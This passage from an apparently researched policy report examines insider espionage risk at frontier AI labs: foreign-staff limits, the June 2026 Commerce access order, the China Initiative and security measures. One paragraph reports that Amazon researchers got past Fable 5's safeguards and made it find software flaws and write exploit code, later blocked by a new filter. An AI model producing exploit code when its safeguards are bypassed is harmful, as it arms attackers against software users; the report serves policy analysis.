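It is not clear how close the labs are to a working attack. Mehta reported that the labs had software able to break certain standards. VandeHei writes that they have not cracked encryption, but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google has told the government of similar, though lesser, progress. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the labs to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

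A description of such a weakness could be short enough to memorise, so limits on outgoing data would protect it no better than they protect a training method. If VandeHei is right, a thief would also need a lot of computing power to turn it into an attack. A state that couldn't afford to compete in training models might still think that computing power worth paying for, because the attack could expose many other countries' secrets at once.

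Systems that adopt the new standards are safe from attacks on the old mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but many other organisations will take longer. Intelligence services also record encrypted messages that they can't yet read. Adopting the new standards won't protect messages they have already recorded, and a diplomatic cable or an informant's name can stay sensitive for decades.

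Simply knowing about the findings early would have been useful. The labs and the government had been discussing them in private since the summer. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the public learned of the problem on 2 December, when the NSA called for faster upgrades and cited what AI companies had told it. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week. A service with a source at either lab could have had months to protect its own communications and record more of other people's communications. It would also have known that the search was worth making, so its mathematicians would not have had to risk spending years on a problem with no solution.

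China might find the same weaknesses without stealing anything. Researchers at universities in Finland and China reported on 30 November that Chinese AI models had helped them find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). These technologies are newer than the ones affected by the findings that OpenAI and Anthropic restricted, but the results show that Chinese models can already help find such weaknesses. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, a stolen finding might give China a head start of roughly that length. An intelligence service could gain more from spending those months reading messages that other governments believe are secure than from having a better chatbot.

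## Whether limits on foreign staff would make the labs safer

Any rule that kept foreign nationals away from frontier models would affect a large share of the people who build them. Katrina Mulligan, who directs OpenAI's national security partnerships, told a conference that "roughly half of our research team aren't U.S. persons", according to ClearanceJobs. In export law, a US person is a citizen, a permanent resident, or someone with refugee status or asylum, so her figure doesn't count immigrants with green cards.

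The labs don't publish their employees' nationalities, but other figures suggest that OpenAI is not unusual. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* says that in July 2023 about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. In CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, China is the most common place of origin, with 50 researchers compared with 14 from India.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, is the most recent count and covers 10,280 researchers worldwide who had papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main events in AI research. Nearly 60% took their first degree in China and 13% in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary of an article by Ma. The summary also cites The Economist's finding that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's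 GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university.

### Why nationality might matter

Supporters of limits can accept that nearly every foreign researcher is honest, because their worry is that some governments can force honest people to help them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work, and officials can also put pressure on an employee's relatives.

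Governments do put pressure on people abroad through their relatives. In 2018 Chinese authorities detained more than 20 relatives of Gulchehra Hoja, a Uyghur journalist in Washington who had reported on the camps in Xinjiang. Hoja is a US citizen, so the case also shows that becoming a citizen of another country doesn't remove the pressure.

There has been the same debate about US government laboratories. The laboratories approved as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in recent years, according to a letter quoted in The Washington Times (2026). The letter's signatories argued that screeners have too many people to check and can't tell who belongs to the Chinese Communist Party. They also warned that Beijing can compel even scientists with no official ties to hand over what they have learned.

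Defence and space companies already follow nationality rules. If a satellite maker shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer, even in its own office, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country, and the company may need a licence. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Many officials think a frontier model is at least as dangerous as a satellite part, so they can reasonably ask why AI labs should have looser rules.

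These industries grew up under such rules, however, and recruited accordingly. OpenAI would have to apply them to half of its existing research team.

### What the labs would lose

The effect on security would also be smaller than it first appears. Take the hypothetical lab from earlier, with 3,000 employees and a 90% chance of having at least one agent, which works out at about 2.3 agents on average. Suppose that half the employees are foreign nationals, and that each is five times as likely as a citizen to be an agent. (The factor of five is invented, since nobody knows the real one.) The citizens would then account for about 0.38 of the 2.3 agents. If the lab dismissed every foreign national, the chance that it still had an agent would be

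1 − e^(−0.38) ≈ 32%.

If the lab then hired 1,500 more citizens to replace them, the chance would rise to about 54%. The lab would have lost about 1,498 honest employees, and a foreign service that learned of the policy would concentrate on recruiting citizens.

Robert Hanssen, Ana Montes and Ahmad Abouammo, who worked at Twitter, were all American citizens who spied for foreign governments. The US agencies' records show that an organisation made up of citizens can still have spies in it for decades. The records don't show that citizens are as likely to spy as foreigners, because those agencies employ hardly any foreigners.

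Researchers who can't work at an American lab will work somewhere else. In 1950 the US government suspected Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, of being a communist and took away his security clearance. It held him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

One returning scientist would probably matter less now. China is producing frontier researchers who have never studied or worked abroad, according to a Hoover Institution and Stanford study described in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026). A scientist who had just left a leading American lab and remembered its methods would be the exception. Researchers from other countries might not choose China. The country has offered them visas and grants with little success, according to The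 Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

A lab can lose foreign staff even if it places no limits on them. In 2025 a Chinese researcher, Yao Shunyu, wrote that he had left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives publicly called China a serious security threat (The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025)). The United States didn't lose him, because Google is also an American company.

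Suspicion can also stop employees from reporting an approach by a foreign service. A researcher on a work visa might have a cousin in Beijing who asks for a favour on behalf of "a friend in government". If the researcher expects the security team to help, they will probably report it. If they expect to lose their access, then their job and then the right to live in the United States, they have good reason to keep quiet. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the Trump administration has proposed ending the 60 days that foreign workers can stay in the country after losing a job, which would make silence more tempting. An employee who hides a contact also gives the foreign service something to threaten them with.

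Mulligan has called for a faster path to citizenship. This would reduce foreign researchers' fear of deportation and let more of them apply for security clearances, which the US government normally gives only to citizens. It would not make their relatives abroad any safer, so a foreign service would keep some of its leverage.

### The access order of June 2026

The US government briefly applied a nationality rule to Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

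The trigger was Amazon researchers' discovery that they could get past Fable 5's safeguards. They made the model identify several software flaws and write code that showed how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. Anthropic later tested less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same flaws.

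Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Many of its employees are foreign nationals, and they lost access too (Albergotti, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026). On 26 June a second letter let them use Mythos 5 again but did not mention Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Commerce lifted the whole order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

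The order would have been poorly suited to stopping spies, because it restricted who could put questions to a model, while most of the secrets in the known cases were in documents and conversations. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that the regulations the order relied on don't count permanent residents as foreign persons. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, had a green card, so the order would not have stopped him from using the models.

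Still, the order came as Washington grew more concerned about insiders and stolen weights, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Officials had earlier considered barring the labs' foreign employees from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after companies objected, according to reporting that Just Security cites. A week before the letter to Anthropic, a presidential memorandum had told agencies to help AI companies vet their staff, which would let foreign employees keep working. Commerce could send another lab a similar letter about its next model.

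Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Lawfare called the likely legal framework "at least facially plausible", because the deemed-export rule covers intangible technology. The Harvard Law Review essay was more doubtful, because someone who types a question into a model never sees its weights or code, but it accepted that giving a foreign employee direct access to the weights probably counts as an export.

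### What happened under the China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, was a much larger attempt to find spies by focusing on one country. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded or been found guilty by then, though other cases were still pending and some defendants were out of reach abroad. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade secret theft.

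Many of the others accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or grants, and several of those cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in 2021. An appeals court threw out the last conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemist in Kansas, in 2024. Charles Lieber, an American chemist at Harvard with no Chinese background, was convicted of lying about his ties to China.

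The initiative also covered a real intelligence operation. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, cultivated a Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation and asked him for information about jet engines. After the FBI confronted the engineer, he agreed to help and lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested Xu in 2018. A US court later sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison. A rule that excluded the engineer would have kept him away from GE's files, but the FBI would not have had his help in catching Xu.

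Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the initiative, said he had found no evidence of racial bias in its decisions, but he accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception of the initiative. Around that time, the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, a group from which the labs also recruit. Some 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The true shares could be lower, because worried scientists may have been more likely to answer.

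### What employment law allows

US law limits a lab's freedom to exclude foreigners. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, which includes ancestry. A lab can't turn down a US citizen for coming from Shanghai, or run extra checks only on employees with Chinese names. The Act makes an exception when an applicant doesn't meet the requirements that a government security programme sets for the job.

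The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers to reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. So OpenAI would probably have broken the law by refusing to hire Alfozan for not being a citizen.

People on temporary work visas don't have this protection. But some federal courts, including courts in California, have let noncitizens sue private employers under an older civil rights law, so a lab that refused all visa holders could still be sued.

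Export rules don't give employers general permission to hire only citizens. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had wrongly used those rules as a reason to turn away refugees and people with asylum. The department dropped the case in 2025.

A lab may ask everyone in a sensitive post about foreign contacts, travel and outside businesses. California law makes this harder if the lab pays an outside firm to investigate, because the employee must agree to the inquiry and can request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want to show a suspect the counterintelligence file. Just Security suggests that the government do the checking and send the lab only a recommendation. This would keep the file from a suspect,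 but it would also make it harder for an honest employee to correct a mistake in it.

### Which rules would have stopped the known cases

The table compares nationality rules with measures that apply to everyone. The OpenAI case and the case of the Iranian engineers at Google rest on allegations, and some entries are guesses.

| Measure | Alfozan at OpenAI | Ding at Google | The Iranian engineers | The Twitter employees |
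|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar foreign nationals without green cards | No | Only if he had no green card | Only those without green cards | Not Abouammo; Alzabarah only if he had no green card |
| Bar everyone who is not a citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes, except anyone who had also become a US citizen | Alzabarah, but not Abouammo |
| Compartmentalisation | No; he was already shut out of the meetings | Perhaps; thousands of people could open the files | Probably not; the sisters' jobs gave them access | Probably Alzabarah, whose job did not require user data |
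| Two-person approval for copying or looking up sensitive data | No | Partly; he could still copy text by hand | Partly; they could still photograph screens | Probably both |
| Clearances for a few posts | No; he was not in such a post | Probably not, for the same reason | Perhaps | Probably not |
| A safe way to report approaches | Unlikely | No; nobody is known to have approached him | No known approach | Perhaps Abouammo, before he took money |

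A ban on noncitizens does best in the table mostly because it removes so many people. A ban on engineers would have stopped nearly all the same defendants. The ban on noncitizens would also have missed Abouammo, the only defendant proven to be a foreign agent. Relying on prosecuted cases also favours nationality rules because of where US investigators have looked hardest.

Compartmentalisation and two-person approval are less effective than their supporters might hope. Anthropic's two-person rule protects model weights, which none of these defendants is known to have taken. At Twitter, requiring a second person to approve each search of users' private details would have been much more useful. Requiring two people for every document would bring research to a halt, but a lab could require them for bulk copying. It could also forbid anyone from being alone in certain rooms, which would have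 made it much harder to hide a recorder in the executive conference room.

Clearances make more sense for the few people who can move a model's weights or switch off its safeguards. The government normally clears only citizens, so requiring clearances would in effect restrict these posts to citizens, but it would affect dozens of posts instead of thousands. Just Security recommends more flexible checks that depend on a person's access. Most employees would have only their immigration status checked and their names compared with government watch lists. People who work with unreleased models would also answer questions about their foreign contacts, and those with access to raw weights would be vetted continuously. An American with a business partner in Riyadh might then face harder questions than a Chinese citizen with no close ties to the Chinese government.

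Such checks would affect people with family in China more than others, even if the rules never mentioned nationality. A lab can limit the harm by moving people to other work instead of dismissing them while it investigates a concern, and by letting them challenge the decision.

The table probably understates the value of a safe way to report approaches, because if an employee reports the first odd request and the lab deals with it, nothing goes missing and no case reaches court. The lab would have to promise that no one will lose their job or visa sponsorship over an honest report, and put employees in touch with the FBI if their relatives are at risk. This would burden a lab far less than losing half its research team. A reporting system won't stop someone who wants to sell secrets, so the lab would still need to watch for unusual copying and search its meeting rooms, whatever passports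 its employees hold.
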